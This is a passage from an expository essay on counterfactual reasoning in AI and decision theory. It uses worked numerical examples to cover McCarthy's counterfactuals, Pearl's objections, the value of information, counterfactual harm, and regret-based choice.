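The 1986 draft illustrates them with the point (1, 2, 3), whose distance from the origin is √(1 + 4 + 9) = √14. (McCarthy wrote √13 by mistake.) If x were 7, the distance would be √(49 + 4 + 9) = √62, or about 7.9. So "if x were 7, the distance would be 20" is false.

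McCarthy contrasts this with a sentence that he says has no apparent truth value: if the point's distance from (2, 2, 2) were 5, its distance from the origin would be 10. This sentence is in fact false, because no point 5 away from (2, 2, 2) is more than about 8.5 from the origin. But the problem he describes does arise if we replace 10 with 6. Some points at distance 5 from (2, 2, 2) are 6 from the origin and others are not, and the "if" clause doesn't specify which to consider. Someone who prefers the closest-world account could move the point as little as possible, which puts it √37 from the origin. McCarthy would rather leave such a sentence without a meaning.

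The answer to a Cartesian counterfactual depends on which coordinates we choose. We can describe the same point (1, 2, 3) by x, the sum x + y, and z, which are 1, 3 and 3. If we now change x to 7 and hold the sum at 3, y becomes −4 and the distance becomes √(49 + 16 + 9) = √74. The point and the "if" clause are the same as before, but we have held x + y constant instead of y. McCarthy recognised this, but thought that in many cases where a counterfactual is intuitively meaningful, one way of dividing the situation into components stands out.

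*Counterfactuals for the Practical Man* (McCarthy, 1990) treats these counterfactuals as a special case of the closest-world account, with distance measured by the number of components that differ. McCarthy thought approximate theories fit that account less well, because a state in such a theory leaves most of the world unspecified.

### The overtaking driver

Many counterfactuals about future choices can be replaced by ordinary conditionals. McCarthy observed in 1985 that "If I had some oars, I'd be able to cross the river" gives a planner no more than "if I get some oars, I'll be able to cross the river". But he couldn't find such a replacement in another example, where someone who has just beaten a train to a level crossing is told that it would have been fatal if another train had been coming on the other track. The speaker criticises the person's strategy by combining what they actually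 did with something that might have been the case.

Costello and McCarthy (1999) write in *Useful Counterfactuals* that counterfactuals let reasoners learn from "experiences that they did not quite have". Their main example is a driver who overtakes near the top of a hill. Nothing happens, but someone tells him that if another car had come over the hill as he passed, he would have hit it head on. They consider a counterfactual useful if believing it can affect behaviour. This one is useful because a driver who believes it will be more careful about passing in future.

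The counterfactual affects the driver's behaviour by implying that passing in such conditions is unsafe, which is not itself a counterfactual claim. Costello and McCarthy complain that on Lewis's theory, counterfactuals have no non-counterfactual consequences apart from tautologies. This is slightly too strong, because on Lewis's account "if A were true, C would be true" implies that A is false or C is true. But the complaint is fair in practice, because a driver who knows that no car came learns nothing new from being told that either no car came or there was a collision.

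To see what the counterfactual contributes, suppose that passing gains the driver 1 unit of utility, a collision costs him 10,000, and staying behind is worth 0. Suppose also that a car comes over the hill during one such pass in 1,000. Until now, he has assumed that he would get back into his lane in 99 of 100 such cases. He therefore puts the risk of a collision at 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, and passing is worth

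1 − 10,000/100,000 = 0.9.

He now accepts that he couldn't have got back in time, whichever car had come. The risk rises to 1 in 1,000, so passing is worth 1 − 10,000/1,000 = −9, and he should stay behind.

The counterfactual gives the driver only one figure in this calculation, the chance of a collision if a car comes. He also has to know how often cars come. If the police had closed the road to oncoming traffic, passing would be safe, even though he would still have hit any car that came over the hill. He also has to assume that the next hill will resemble this one, because hindsight improves a forecast only if the relevant conditions persist. Finally, he has to want to avoid collisions.

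| What the driver values | Worth of passing at a risk of 1 in 100,000 | Worth of passing at a risk of 1 in 1,000 | What he does on learning of the higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved (1) and avoiding a collision (10,000) | 0.9 | −9 | Stops passing |
| Only time saved (1) | 1 | 1 | Goes on passing |
| Time saved (1) and avoiding a collision (1,000,000) | −9 | −999 | Stays behind, as before |

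All three drivers learn the same fact and draw the same conclusion about the risk. The driver who values only time keeps passing, and the driver who dreads collisions stays behind, as he always did on such hills. The ordinary driver stops passing because his estimate of the risk has risen above 1 in 10,000, his break-even point. If he had already believed the risk was 1 in 2,000, he would have been staying behind, and the news would not have changed his behavior either.

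Costello and McCarthy's test therefore combines two conditions, and a counterfactual can meet one without the other. Whether it has consequences that are not counterfactual depends on the hearer's theory of the road. Its effect on his behaviour also depends on his goals, his options and what he believed before. Using the word "unsafe" already assumes that he wants to avoid collisions. A neutral version would be that one pass in 1,000 on this hill ends in a crash.

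McCarthy (2006) retells the story in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* with a policeman who gives the driver a ticket for reckless driving. No harm was done, so the policeman has to justify the ticket by what would have happened. Hoyer argued that responsibility should depend on the predicted outcome of an act rather than its actual one. The policeman applies this principle, though he supports the prediction with a counterfactual.

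McCarthy's driver could argue that if a car had been coming, he would have seen its headlights reflected on a barn at the top of the hill. In the figures above, if this warning would have let him pull back 99 times in 100, the risk returns to 1 in 100,000 and passing is again worth 0.9. The driver and the policeman can therefore have a sensible argument about facts. But it would be odd for the driver to ask what kind of car the policeman had in mind, because the counterfactual has to be only precise enough to support a conclusion about passing, and almost any car would lead to the same one. McCarthy explains in *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories* that "what if another car had come" is an approximate idea that nobody can define completely, but it is much less approximate than "what if wishes were horses".

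The policeman's remark can still be useful to the driver, despite the theorem that an ideal reasoner gains nothing by adding her own counterfactual conclusions to her evidence. The driver hadn't worked out what would have happened, and the policeman may know the road better than he does.

### Pearl's objections

The Electronic Newsletter on Reasoning about Actions and Change (June 2000) published Pearl's exchange with Costello and McCarthy in a public review of their paper *Useful Counterfactuals*. Pearl objected to the title because he thought all true counterfactuals are useful, since they carry the same knowledge as scientific laws. From Ohm's law, for example, we can work out what the voltage across a resistor would have been if the current had been different. Pearl found nothing in the paper's list of uses that was special to counterfactuals, and he thought its claims would remain true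 if "knowledge" replaced "counterfactual" throughout. For him, the interesting questions were therefore why people put knowledge in this form and how to interpret it.

Costello and McCarthy replied with the counterfactual about Caesar's catapults, from which it is hard to learn anything. They also discussed Pearl's example of a firing squad, in which the prisoner would have died even if one rifleman had held his fire. Pearl hadn't explained how believing this would help anyone design a better firing squad or help the prisoner escape. They guessed, with a probability of at least 0.8, that this counterfactual was useless in the daily lives of most Americans. They objected that it comes entirely from theory, whereas the driver's counterfactual concerns a particular experience and something that almost happened. Their answer to Pearl was that people use counterfactuals because doing so has useful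 consequences.

Pearl is right that a true counterfactual contains knowledge that somebody might use, but his argument doesn't show that it is useful to everybody who believes it. Knowing Ohm's law is no use to a person who never deals with electricity, just as knowing the risk of a collision is no use to the driver who values only time. Pearl means knowledge that could serve some goal, while Costello and McCarthy ask whether it serves the goals a particular agent has.

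By that standard, though, they dismissed the firing squad example too quickly. A friend of the prisoner might have enough money to bribe only one person. If she learns that the prisoner would die even if one rifleman held his fire, she should offer the money to the captain instead. This counterfactual comes from theory alone, yet it changes what she does, so neither its subject nor its origin makes it useless. Most Americans have no use for it only because they have no goal, such as saving a prisoner, that it would help them achieve.

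Their answer about why people use counterfactuals is also incomplete, because the policeman could simply have said that passing on that hill is unsafe. From the counterfactual, the driver also learns *how* the pass could have gone wrong, and he can check that claim against what he knows about the barn. Neither side makes this argument, but it would explain why a hearer might prefer the longer sentence.

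Pearl's other main objection concerns how Costello and McCarthy decide what to hold constant. He agreed that every account of counterfactuals holds something constant, and his own answer is to hold the *mechanisms* constant, meaning the functions in a structural causal model, apart from the one we deliberately change. He illustrates the need for functions with the rule "if A then B". If A and B are both true, the rule doesn't determine whether B would have been false had A been false, because it only covers cases where A is true. Someone has to complete it into a function that also specifies what happens to B without A.

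Pearl acknowledged that this commitment requires us to give some sentences the special status of mechanisms, with one mechanism for each variable. But he didn't believe that anyone can reason counterfactually without this commitment. "If the rifleman had not shot" describes a state of affairs, and we have to translate it into a change to a particular mechanism before we can work out what follows.

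Costello and McCarthy proved that a counterfactual is true in a causal model if and only if it is true in a corresponding Cartesian structure. Pearl thought this theorem was irrelevant, and Costello and McCarthy agreed that it doesn't explain where Cartesian structures or causal mechanisms come from. They saw no major technical difference between the two approaches. Their approach applied to common-sense theories written in logic, while Pearl's used equations and applied to other subjects.

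Another reviewer, Graham White, asked whether their theory allows people to change coordinates, as physicists often do to make a problem easier. Costello and McCarthy said that it allows changes of vocabulary for convenience. But replacing y with x + y changed the answer in the example above from √62 to √74, so not every change is harmless. Pearl's rule explains which changes are harmless. If we hold the mechanisms constant, we get the same answer in any coordinates, but the answer may change if we instead hold constant whichever quantities we chose as coordinates. Pearl's position is stronger on this question, although applying his rule still requires someone to know the mechanisms.

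### A firm and a tax

The economist Jacob Marschak had connected the two parts of this dispute almost half a century earlier. In *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953), he starts from the idea that knowledge is useful if it helps someone make the best decision, and then asks which knowledge a given decision requires. His example is a monopolist who must choose how much to produce when the government taxes each unit sold.

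Suppose that customers pay a price p = 10 − q when the firm sells q units, that the tax is t per unit, and that production costs nothing. The firm's profit is

(10 − q − t) × q = (10 − t)q − q²,

which is highest when q = (10 − t)/2. At a tax of 2, the best output is 4.

| Output | Profit at a tax of 2 | Profit at a tax of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 |

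As long as the tax stays at 2, the firm needs very little theory. It can try different outputs, record the profits, and choose the most profitable one without knowing why profits rise and then fall. Once the government announces a tax of 4, the record becomes misleading. It still shows 4 as the best output, but the best output is now 3, and a firm that trusts the record will earn 8 instead of 9.

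The firm that makes this mistake changes the tax but holds the old profit curve constant. The profit curve isn't a mechanism in Pearl's sense, because it depends partly on the tax. The customers' behaviour stays the same, so the firm should hold that constant while it replaces the old tax with the new one. This is the same problem as the choice between y and x + y.

The firm still doesn't need a complete model of its market, or even the demand curve, to find its new best output. If it knows that the tax is deducted from its revenue, it can subtract the extra tax of 2 per unit from the recorded profits. An output of 3 then gives a profit of 15 − 6 = 9, and an output of 4 gives 16 − 8 = 8. The economist James Heckman later gave the name "Marschak's Maxim" to the lesson that many decisions require only some combination of the facts in a full model.

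A decision maker's goal determines which combination she needs. In the same market, a tax official who wants revenue can predict that the firm will sell (10 − t)/2 units, so the tax will raise t(10 − t)/2. That is 8 at a tax of 2, 12 at a tax of 4, and at most 12.5, at a tax of 5. Unlike the firm, she has to know how the firm chooses its output. A manager whose contract obliges him to deliver exactly 4 units can use the tax to work out his profit, but the tax gives him no reason to change his output.

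### The value of information

Costello and McCarthy's test gives a yes or a no. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, proposed a way to measure the amount in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The *value of information* is the expected utility of a decision maker who will get the information before she chooses, minus her expected utility if she has to choose without it. If E is what she might learn and e is one possible answer,

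value of E = Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) − max EU(a),

where the sum runs over the possible answers and each maximum is over the available actions. For someone who values each extra dollar equally and measures utility in dollars, this is the most that she should pay for the information.

Suppose the ordinary driver is on unfamiliar roads where the hills look alike, but nine in ten carry a risk of 1 in 100,000 and the tenth carries a risk of 1 in 1,000. Passing on an unknown hill is worth 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = −0.09, so he should always stay behind and get 0. If a sign told him which kind of hill he was on, he would pass on the nine safer ones and stay behind on the tenth, so the sign is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 per hill on average. It is worth nothing to the driver who values only time, because he would pass anyway, or to the driver who always stays behind.

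The value is zero whenever one action is best for every possible answer, which is consistent with the idea that knowledge is useful only if it can change what someone does. It is never negative for a decision maker who maximises expected utility and can ignore the information without penalty.

Howard thought that attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of information outside communications had largely failed because they considered the probabilities of events but not their consequences. In his example, a company is bidding for a contract. Its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its rivals' lowest bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 9/32. Knowing its own cost in advance would let it adjust its bid slightly, which is worth only 1/96. Knowing the rivals' lowest bid would let it bid just below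 it whenever it expected to profit at that price, which is worth 27/96. By Shannon's measure, the company's uncertainty about the rivals' bid is only one bit greater than its uncertainty about its own cost, but resolving it is worth 27 times as much.

### Information about what a decision would do

Howard's method compares a choice made with a piece of information to one made without it. This works for the rivals' bid because the company's own bid doesn't affect it. But suppose a patient is deciding whether to take a drug and wants to know whether she will recover. A clairvoyant can't simply tell her before she decides, because the answer may depend on what she decides. Howard's formula can't assign a value to information about her recovery, even though it seems like the most valuable information she could get.

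In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), David Heckerman and Ross Shachter deal with this problem by replacing the outcome with what they call a *mapping variable*, which records the outcome that would follow from each possible decision. With two decisions and two outcomes, it has four possible values: the patient would recover either way, only with the drug, only without it, or not at all. Her choice determines which of the outcomes occurs, but it does not affect which of the four kinds of patient she is. The clairvoyant can therefore tell her the value of the mapping variable before she chooses, and Howard's formula applies.

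A mapping variable is counterfactual because it gives the outcome of each decision the patient could make, including those she will not make. It plays the same role as the background factors in a structural causal model. Heckerman and Shachter represent decision problems so that everything the decision affects is a fixed function of the decision and of variables it does not affect. They also define causes relative to the available decisions, so a claim about causes can change when the decision maker's options change.

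The trial in the previous section shows why action conditionals are not enough, since it did not determine what share ε of patients recover only with the drug.

| What would happen to the patient | Share of patients | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 1/2 − ε | Either |
| Recovers only with the drug | ε | Take it |
| Recovers only without the drug | ε | Refuse it |
| Never recovers | 1/2 − ε | Either |

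If recovery has utility 1 and failure has utility 0, a patient who doesn't know which kind she is has an expected utility of 1/2 whichever of the two options she chooses. If she could find out, she would recover unless she belonged to the group that never recovers, so her expected utility would be 1/2 + ε. The information is therefore worth ε, which can range from 0 to 1/2. To calculate ε, she needs to know a counterfactual fact: how often a patient's outcome would be the same under both options.

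Not every test requires such a calculation. In the invented drug example from the beginning, a doctor who could test for resistance would give the drug to the resistant quarter of patients, all of whom would survive, and withhold it from the rest, of whom 30% would survive. Overall survival would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 47.5%, compared with 40% if nobody took the drug, so the test would raise survival by 7.5 percentage points. The doctor needs only the action conditionals for resistant and other patients, because the drug has no effect on resistance.

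The mapping variable is useful when nobody yet knows what to test for, because no test that a doctor could carry out before the decision would be worth more than knowing its value. In the invented population, 52.5% of patients would die either way, so knowing exactly how each patient would respond would raise survival to 47.5%. Testing for resistance achieves the same rate, so no other test could raise survival further.

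An official who knew only that 25% of patients survive with the drug and 40% without it couldn't work this out. But those figures do imply that between 40% and 65% of patients would survive under at least one of the two treatments, so a test can't raise survival by more than 25 percentage points. If the test costs more than that gain is worth, she can turn it down without knowing how any patient would have responded to the treatment he didn't get.

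## Proofs about choice: when the goal itself refers to what would have happened

An official who cares only about how many patients survive can turn down an expensive test without knowing how any patient would have responded to the other treatment. The statistician Philip Dawid thinks decision makers in general can do without such knowledge. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) objects that a researcher's conclusions may depend on untestable assumptions about what would have happened to a patient under another treatment, which nobody can observe.

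The argument is short. Suppose that utility u(a, y) depends only on the action a and on the outcome y that actually follows. Then

EU(a) = Σ P(y | do(a)) × u(a, y), summed over the outcomes y.

To choose an action, we need one distribution of outcomes for each available action. We don't need to know how the outcomes of different actions are related in the same person.

Someone who believes that every patient has a definite outcome under each option reaches the same result. Let q(y₀, y₁) be the share of patients whose outcome would be y₀ without treatment and y₁ with it. The expected utility of treating is the sum of q(y₀, y₁) × u(1, y₁) over all pairs. Since u(1, y₁) doesn't depend on y₀, we can first sum q over y₀, which gives the share of patients with outcome y₁ under treatment. A randomised trial measures this share. Once it is known, the expected utility of treating doesn't depend on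 how many patients would have done better without treatment.

The algebra is beyond dispute. Anyone who thinks that a choice can require more than action conditionals has to reject the premise about utility.

### A penalty for making people worse off

In models A and B, X = 1 now means that a doctor treats a patient, and Y = 1 means that the patient recovers. Treatment does nothing in model A, while in model B it cures half the patients and prevents the other half from recovering. In both models, the recovery rate is 50% with or without treatment.

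Now suppose the doctor values each recovery at 1 but subtracts h for each patient she makes worse off than he would otherwise have been.

| When the doctor subtracts h | Model A: treat | Model A: don't treat | Model B: treat | Model B: don't treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| When treating made him worse off | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5h | 0.5 |
| When her choice, either way, made him worse off | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5h | 0.5 − 0.5h |

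In the middle row, treating loses her nothing under model A and 0.5h under model B. If she gives model B a probability p, her expected loss from treating is 0.5ph. Experiments on X and Y cannot show which model is true, so more trials would not change p, however many she ran. If treatment also relieves pain, which she values at g, she should treat if g is greater than 0.5ph.

The tie returns in the bottom row, where she blames herself as much for withholding a cure as for giving a harmful drug. So even when a goal refers to what would have happened, the choice doesn't have to depend on which model is true. It does in the middle row because she treats the two kinds of failure differently there.

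### Harm compared with a default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the middle row into a general definition. They start from a common philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Their version compares the action a with a default action ā, such as giving a placebo. After a has led to outcome y, the harm is

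Σ P(Y would have been y* under ā | a, y) × max(0, u(ā, y*) − u(a, y)), summed over y*.

The probability is a hindsight counterfactual because it uses the actual outcome as evidence about the case. Because of the maximum, the sum includes only the possibilities in which the person would have been better off. Benefit is the same sum with the two utilities swapped. To judge an action in advance, the agent averages harm and benefit over the action's possible outcomes.

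Any difference between two utilities is either a gain or a loss, so it follows that

EU(a) − EU(ā) = expected benefit − expected harm.

An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. Richens and colleagues make an agent harm-averse by subtracting a further multiple of the expected harm from its expected utility, as h does in the doctor's calculation.

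In the main example from Richens and colleagues, half of all untreated patients die. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments therefore raise survival by 30 percentage points. Half of the people treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, compared with zero for treatment 1. Its expected benefit is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for treatment 1. A harm-averse doctor prefers treatment 1, and according to Richens and colleagues, real doctors do too.

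Designers could get the same behaviour by giving the agent a worse score for a death after treatment 2, but only as long as the treatments' effects stay the same. Suppose treatment 1 becomes the one that cures 80% and kills 20%, while treatment 2 becomes the harmless one. Both recovery rates remain at 80%, so the agent keeps choosing treatment 1, even if its designers retrain it on new data.

Richens and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. For any objective that scores only the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome, some change in how outcomes arise will make a strictly harmful policy optimal. The proof requires a default action and at least two others, and it assumes that the user's preferences depend on outcomes and not just on the agent's action. Maximising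 the harm-penalised utility never leads to a strictly harmful policy.

The theorem shows only that a bad change exists, not that one is likely. An agent that maximises the user's own expected utility can make a strictly harmful choice only when that choice ties with a less harmful action, because the less harmful action must be at least as good and can't be better. Most importantly, the harm-averse agent avoids the mistake because the theorem assumes it has the correct causal model after the change. In the example, records of treatments and recoveries don't show that the treatments have swapped roles, so a harm-averse agent with only those records would make the same mistake. Richens and colleagues describe upper bounds on harm for agents that lack the model, but here the bound is 0.2 for both treatments, so it doesn't distinguish them.

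Harm aversion also differs from ordinary caution about risk. Suppose Alice has invested $80 and expects a return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received. An assistant that subtracts λ times the variance from the expected return never makes the trade, whatever the value of λ. At λ = 0.0035, for example, it cancels the investment, because cancelling scores 80 and the trade scores 110 − 35 = 75. A harm-averse assistant never lowers Alice's expected return, because it doesn't count losses that she would have suffered anyway.

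This problem is less serious for risk aversion than it seems. Leaving the investment alone scores 100 − 10,000λ, so anyone with λ above 0.002 would have kept the $80. Alice invested it, so if she weighs mean against variance in this way, her λ is at most 0.002. An assistant with the same λ would multiply her investment at least two and a half times, and she would prefer that to the trade.

Harm aversion can also change a choice when the options aren't tied. Richens and colleagues used a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, and measured harm relative to a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest expected improvement was 19.3 mg a day, but with a harm aversion of 100 the preferred dose fell to 17.3 mg. A lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment effect by 2%. The calculation assumes that the random part of a patient's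 result would have been the same at a dose of zero, which the trials alone can't confirm.

### Which goals a trial can serve

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, work out exactly which goals of this kind leave the choice to the data. They use losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed. A *counterfactual loss* may depend on the decision d and on the outcomes y₀, y₁, … that would follow from every option. It is *additive* if we can write it as

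ℓ(d; y₀, y₁, …) = c(y₀, y₁, …) + Σ wₖ(d, yₖ), summed over the options k.

The term c can combine the outcomes in any way but can't depend on the decision. Each weight wₖ depends only on the decision and the outcome of option k.

Suppose that the data come from a trial, or from records in which the decision was as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics, and that such people sometimes received each option. Koch and Imai prove that these data determine the difference in expected loss between every two policies if and only if the loss is additive. If the loss is additive, c cancels when we compare two policies, and the average of the remaining sum depends only on the separate distribution of each outcome, which the data determine. If the loss isn't additive, two populations can produce identical data even though the difference in expected loss between two policies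 isn't the same in both.

The doctor's penalties illustrate the condition. The harm from treating is h × Y₀(1 − Y₁), where Y₀ and Y₁ are the outcomes without and with treatment. This is a product of two outcomes that nobody sees together, so a trial can't determine its average. If she also penalises failures to treat, the difference between her two penalties is

h × [Y₀(1 − Y₁) − Y₁(1 − Y₀)] = h × (Y₀ − Y₁).

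The products cancel, and a trial can estimate what remains.

With only two options, every additive loss ranks policies the same way as some ordinary loss that depends only on the actual outcome. So either a doctor with two options can restate her goal without counterfactuals, or she needs assumptions beyond a trial's results to pursue it fully. With three options, a goal may be impossible to restate without counterfactuals even though a trial's results are enough to pursue it fully. In Koch and Imai's example, a judge can release a suspect until his court date, release him under supervision, or detain him. Detention prevents crime, but the judge regrets detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released.

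Suppose a new crime costs 10, supervision costs 1 and detention costs 4, with a further 4 for each needless detention. Consider two groups of suspects, with invented rates:

| | Release | Supervise | Detain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: no new crime | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Group 1: expected loss without regret | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Group 1: expected loss with regret | 9 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Group 2: no new crime | 40% | 60% | 100% |
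| Group 2: expected loss without regret | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Group 2: expected loss with regret | 6 | 5 | 5.6 |

The judge should detain everyone if she ignores regret, but if she counts it, she should detain group 1 and supervise group 2. Supervision has the same results in both groups, and so does detention, so an ordinary loss would have to rank the two actions the same way in both groups and could not recommend a different one for each. The judge still needs only the percentages in the table, which experiments can supply. Dawid's conclusion therefore holds here although his premise about utility does not, because the outcome distribution under each action is enough to make the choice.

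The judge may also want to add a penalty for releasing someone whose crime supervision would have prevented. That penalty is again a product, so the percentages no longer suffice. They would suffice if supervision never caused a crime, because the share of suspects whose crime it would prevent would then be 60% − 10% = 50% in group 1 and 20% in group 2. More generally, Koch and Imai prove that every counterfactual loss is additive if the outcome is either good or bad and the options can be ordered so that moving up the order never turns anyone's good outcome into a bad one. But the separate results for each option can't show that this ordering holds for everyone.

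### The dispute over personalised treatment

Records of what people choose for themselves can supply some of the information that trials lack. Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Personalized decision making*, imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% and kill another 10%. If everyone who chooses freely survives, whether or not they take the drug, then the drug must affect some people, since otherwise 10% would die whatever they chose.

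Their main example concerns another invented drug. In a trial, 49% of patients survive with it and 21% without it, and the figures are practically the same for men and women. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose to take it. Among men, the survival rate is 70% both for those who take it and for those who don't. Among women, it is 27% for those who take it and 70% for those who don't.

We can work out the men's responses by subtraction:

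1. Men who choose the drug and survive make up 0.7 × 70% = 49% of all men. When every man in the trial's treatment group gets the drug, 49% survive in total. So the men who would have avoided it all die if they get it.
2. Men who avoid the drug and survive make up 0.3 × 70% = 21% of all men. When nobody gets the drug, 21% survive in total. So the men who would have chosen it all die without it.

The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%. The same steps for women give a different picture.

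| What would happen to the patient | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Survives only with the drug | 49% | 28% |
| Survives only without the drug | 21% | 0% |
| Survives either way | 0% | 21% |
| Dies either way | 30% | 51% |

The trial alone would have allowed for the drug killing anywhere from 0 to 21% of patients of either sex. The subtraction assumes that people who choose a drug respond to it as they would if a researcher had assigned it to them. It also gives exact answers only because Mueller and Pearl picked numbers at the very edge of what is possible, and real data would usually leave a range.

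Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man has a difficult decision. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, reply that this approach is "dangerously misguided". Under their decision-theoretic rule, the advice is the same for both sexes, because the drug raises the chance of survival from 21% to 49%. Dawid also called Pearl's proposal "utterly meaningless" in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*.

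The proposal becomes definite once we specify the penalty. Per hundred men, treatment saves 49 who would have died and kills 21 who would have lived, a net gain of 28 lives. A doctor who applies a penalty h to each death caused by treatment should therefore treat men if 28 is greater than 21h, or h is less than 4/3. At h = 2 she should treat women but not men, and 28 more men in every hundred die as a result. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, point out that when the outcome is death, the counterfactual approach in general lets more people die, and they consider this perhaps the most serious problem for anyone making policy for a population. It must do so whenever the two approaches disagree, because the rival approach by definition chooses the policy with the fewest deaths.

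In this example, though, both sides should favour a third policy. Every man the drug would save chooses it, and every man it would kill avoids it, so if doctors give the drug only to men who want it, 70% survive and the drug kills nobody. Dawid and Senn's rule leads to this policy if we treat a man's inclination as one of his characteristics, and the policy incurs no penalty for harm. The dispute remains only where doctors can't use the patient's inclination, for example when he is unconscious.

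Mueller and Pearl also argue that the table shows what further research could achieve. If doctors found a marker for the men whom the drug would kill, 70% of men could survive instead of 49%. That is a good reason to look for a marker, even for someone who cares only about survival. The argument is about the value of information, so it doesn't support a penalty for harm.

### Regret

A person who wants to avoid regret also has a goal that refers to what would have happened. The simplest measure of regret is the utility of the best outcome she could have had minus the utility of the one she got. Her decision doesn't affect the first term, so minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected utility, and a person whose regret is proportional to this difference should choose as if she felt none.

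Regret makes a difference if large regrets weigh more than proportionally. David Bell proposed a theory of this kind in 1982, as did the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. In Loomes and Sugden's version, a person compares two options in each state of the world, puts the difference in value through a function Q, and averages the results. Q treats gains and losses symmetrically but magnifies large differences. Suppose that Q squares each difference and keeps its sign, and that a die determines what three bets pay:

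| Bet | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $0 | $10 | $20 |
| b | $10 | $20 | $0 |
| c | $20 | $0 | $10 |

Each bet pays $0, $10 or $20 with equal probability, so a person with an ordinary utility function is indifferent between them. Compared with b, bet a loses by $10 in two columns and wins by $20 in the third. Someone who squares each difference and keeps its sign gets −100, −100 and +400, so she prefers a to b. By the same calculation she prefers b to c, and c to a. A dealer could charge her a few cents for each of three exchanges and leave her with the bet she started with.

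Loomes and Sugden thought it no less rational to act on such feelings than to follow the usual axioms, and their theory can explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Caring about what would have happened also doesn't have to lead to the circle. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch and colleagues (2026) show that preferences based on a counterfactual loss never run in circles (they are transitive) and satisfy a generalised form of the standard axioms of expected utility. A counterfactual loss gives each option one number, taking all the options into account. In Loomes and Sugden's pairwise comparisons, what she would regret about holding a depends on whether the alternative is b or c. If she instead compares each bet with the best of all three, she is equally likely to miss out on $20, $10 or nothing whichever she picks, so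 she is indifferent again.

The gambler can calculate all this because she can see from the die what the other bets would have paid, but a patient rarely finds out what the other treatment would have done to him. With Q as above and three or more possible outcomes, Koch and Imai's theorem implies that trial results alone would not always determine his choice.

### Whether such goals are reasonable

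A utility function can represent anything a person cares about, and people care whether they caused a death or merely failed to prevent one. In Koch and colleagues' analysis, an ordinary utility function requires the additional axiom that decision makers are indifferent to what would have happened if they had chosen differently. A judge has good reason to reject that axiom, because detaining someone who would have committed no crime wrongs him, and that wrong does not appear in crime figures.

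However, consistency is a low standard. Suppose an unconscious man needs Mueller and Pearl's drug and nobody knows his inclinations. His chance of survival is 49% with the drug and 21% without it. If all he wants is to live, a doctor who withholds it to avoid the risk of killing him can't say she is doing so for his sake. Her case differs from that of a surgeon who refuses to kill one patient and use his organs to save five, although defenders of the penalty may point out that the surgeon also accepts more deaths. The surgeon's patient would die for the benefit of others, while any man about whom the doctor knows only this much has a better chance of surviving with the drug.

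Mueller and Pearl reply that patients differ. They return to the drug that may save 10% and kill 10%, and suppose that it also gives temporary pain relief. If it affects nobody's survival, everyone would want it, but if it saves some and kills others, they expect people without urgent pain to be afraid of it. Yet such a person has a 10% chance of dying either way, so the fear makes sense only if she would rather die of the disease than of the drug. Some people may well feel that way, and a doctor should respect that preference. Their other example is a patient who takes the drug because it didn't harm a relative. The relative's response is evidence about how she would respond, and ordinary expected utility can already take that into account.

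The choice of default is another difficulty. In model B, treating carries a penalty of 0.5h if the default is to do nothing. If treatment is already standard, withholding it carries that penalty instead. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo or normal clinical practice as the default, depending on the case. So the advice can change when practice changes, even if the drug and the patients stay the same.

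Gelman and Mikhaeil, in *Russian roulette*, show that a utility in which killing counts for more than saving can lead to paradoxical choices. In a simple version, a man must play with one of two revolvers, each loaded with one bullet and spun separately. The one in his hand has six chambers, and the other has seven. Switching saves him if only the first gun would have fired, which has probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42. It kills him if only the second would have fired, which has probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. If killing counts for more than 1.2 times as much as saving, he maximizes expected utility by keeping the more dangerous gun.

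Gelman and Mikhaeil avoid the paradox by treating the unrealised outcomes as random instead of fixed in advance. If nothing determines where the cylinder of the unused gun would have stopped, there is no fact about whether that gun would have killed the person choosing, and he can only compare a risk of 1/7 with a risk of 1/6. A penalty for harm is easier to defend when a known mechanism determines what would have happened, as when an autopsy finds that a drug destroyed a patient's liver and that his disease was mild.

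## Proofs about competence: what a successful agent must know about its world

An agent with a goal and a model of its world can calculate what to do. Several theorems show that, conversely, an agent that chooses well must know certain things about its world.

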